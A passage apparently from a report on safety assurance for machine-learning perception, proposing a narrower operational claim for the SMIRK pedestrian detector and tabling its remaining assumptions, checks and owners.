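Hodge and colleagues also caution that developers may not know the full environment at design time, that results from design-time verification may not carry over to operation, and that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when a system has left its domain. They give examples of shifts that start inside the system, such as a camera mounting that degrades and begins to vibrate, or a temperature module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Such a fault can mislead the monitor as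 well as the model. If a software update switched the DLR drone's altitude data from metres to feet, an altitude of 15 m would appear as 49 and pass a check that should reject it.

### A narrower claim for SMIRK

The claim that SMIRK's requirements "continue to be satisfied" in operation could be replaced with one that its detector supports:

In simulated clear daylight, the autoencoder rejected every sphere, cone, cube and pyramid that the network mistook for a pedestrian at 10 m or more. With the autoencoder on, the component gave a false positive on 0.015% of verification images within 80 m and missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of those within 50 m. If the autoencoder rejects nothing in operation, that is not evidence that the network still recognises pedestrians, or that the light, weather and mix of pedestrians match those in the tests.

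The remaining assumptions then need a check and an owner. The owners below are suggestions, since the safety case doesn't assign any.

| Remaining assumption | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects that could cause ghost braking are as easy to reject as the test shapes | Measure the rejection rate separately for animals, traffic cones and other likely objects | Independent test team |
| The detector rarely rejects real pedestrians | Measure rejections for each kind of pedestrian and for each approach, starting with road workers | Detector developers |
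| The network recognises pedestrians as well as in the tests | Label a random sample of encounters in which the radar reported an imminent collision | Operations team |
| The car operates in clear daylight | Add light and visibility sensors, or run a second autoencoder on the whole image and measure its detection rate for dusk and fog | System engineers |
| The driver brakes when SMIRK doesn't | Test this with drivers, and decide whether a rejection should trigger a warning | Human-factors specialist |
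| The radar reports every object on a collision course | Compare the simulated radar signatures with real ones | Radar specialist |
| The detector is working | Feed it a stored image of a cube at every start and confirm that it rejects it | Software team |

The safety case assumes that the human driver will control the car when SMIRK detects an anomaly, but SMIRK works in the background and has no display. A driver who relies on it would not know that it had rejected the person ahead as an anomaly.

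Checking whether the network still recognises pedestrians is easier for SMIRK than for the stop-sign car, because SMIRK's radar reports objects independently of the network. The operator can use these reports to find encounters to label, including those in which the network found nobody. The limit on the miss rate is also much looser, at 7% instead of 0.2%. If the operator applied this limit to encounters and the true miss rate were about 3%, a few hundred independent encounters with pedestrians would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%, compared with about 45,000 labelled signs for the stop-sign car.
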